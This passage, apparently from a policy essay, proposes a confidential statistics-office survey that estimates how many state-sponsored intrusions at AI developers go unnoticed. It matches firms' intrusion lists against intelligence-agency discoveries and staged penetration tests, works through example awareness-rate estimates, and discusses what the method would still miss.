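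A national statistics office with security-cleared staff could do this if a law kept the answers from regulators, prosecutors and anyone suing the firms. No US agency is the obvious choice for the job. Defense One (2026) reported in July that the White House had directed security agencies to help protect American AI, but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum technology.

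Each firm's security team would send the office a monthly list of suspected state intrusions, with the date it noticed each one and its evidence. The office would time-stamp the lists and allow no later changes. When an intelligence agency discovered an intrusion, it could warn the firm at once without compromising the survey, because the office would check whether the intrusion was already on the firm's latest list. The agency would mark any case it had learned about from the victim so that the office could exclude it.

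Meanwhile, testers would attack each firm on dates its defenders did not know. A test would count as noticed if it appeared on the firm's next list. The office would match incidents, not just company names.

Suppose that over three years the agencies independently discover 12 state intrusions at the 20 firms, and that three of the 12 were already on the firms' lists. The awareness rate is 25%. If the lists contain six real state intrusions in all, the estimated total is

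6 / 0.25 = 24

With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the awareness rate runs from about 5% to 57%. The total could be anywhere from the 15 already known to about 110. This range is wide, but the 20 "no" answers alone would have been compatible with any total.

The staged tests provide a second estimate. If defenders notice 12 of 40 tests, the awareness rate is 30%, with an interval from 17% to 47%. The agencies see real spies, but not a random sample of them. The office can schedule tests at random but can't be sure that the testers behave like spies. Because the two estimates have different weaknesses, it would be somewhat reassuring if both came out near 25% or 30%. If the tests gave 80% and the agencies' cases 10%, the testers were probably too easy to notice.

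Linking would also help the office catch some false alarms, which it couldn't do with a list of victims. An agency that tracks a foreign service's servers could tell the office that an intruder on a firm's list was probably an ordinary criminal. This would work only for attackers the agency knows.

The office should publish only the awareness rate and a range for the total, with no breakdown by firm or year. Its linked file would be valuable to spies because it would show which intrusions their victims had missed. Deccan Chronicle's *China-linked Hackers Likely Breached US Agencies like FBI and CIA, Using AI* (2026) relays a New York Times report from early December, and The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* reports that the targeted systems included classified ones. If the FBI and the CIA can't keep such intruders out, a statistics office should assume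 that it can't either. It could keep the file offline, replace names with codes, and delete the details of each incident after matching it.

### What it would still miss

The estimate of 24 is too low if firms and agencies tend to catch the same careless intruders. An intelligence service that neither can detect would not change any number in the file, whether it had entered one developer or all 20. The tests would not expose it either, unless the testers happened to use its methods.

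Agencies may also not warn firms about their most sensitive cases, because a warning could reveal how they watch the attackers. These cases are likely to involve the most capable intelligence services, whose intrusions firms may rarely notice without help. Leaving these cases out would make the estimated awareness rate too high.

The survey would mostly miss spying done through people. An engineer who describes a training method to a foreign contact over dinner leaves no trace in a network log, and testers can't ethically recruit employees to betray their employer. The survey would also miss thefts from suppliers that hold developers' secrets unless those suppliers took part too, and each additional supplier would make the file more attractive to steal.

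An awareness rate measured over three years may be out of date by the time the office publishes it. Attackers now use AI to find ways in and avoid detection, while defenders use AI to read logs that nobody had time to read before. Either side could gain enough in a year to change the rate substantially. The office could track changes by running more staged tests, but 40 tests a year would reliably detect only a large change, such as a fall from 50% to 20%.
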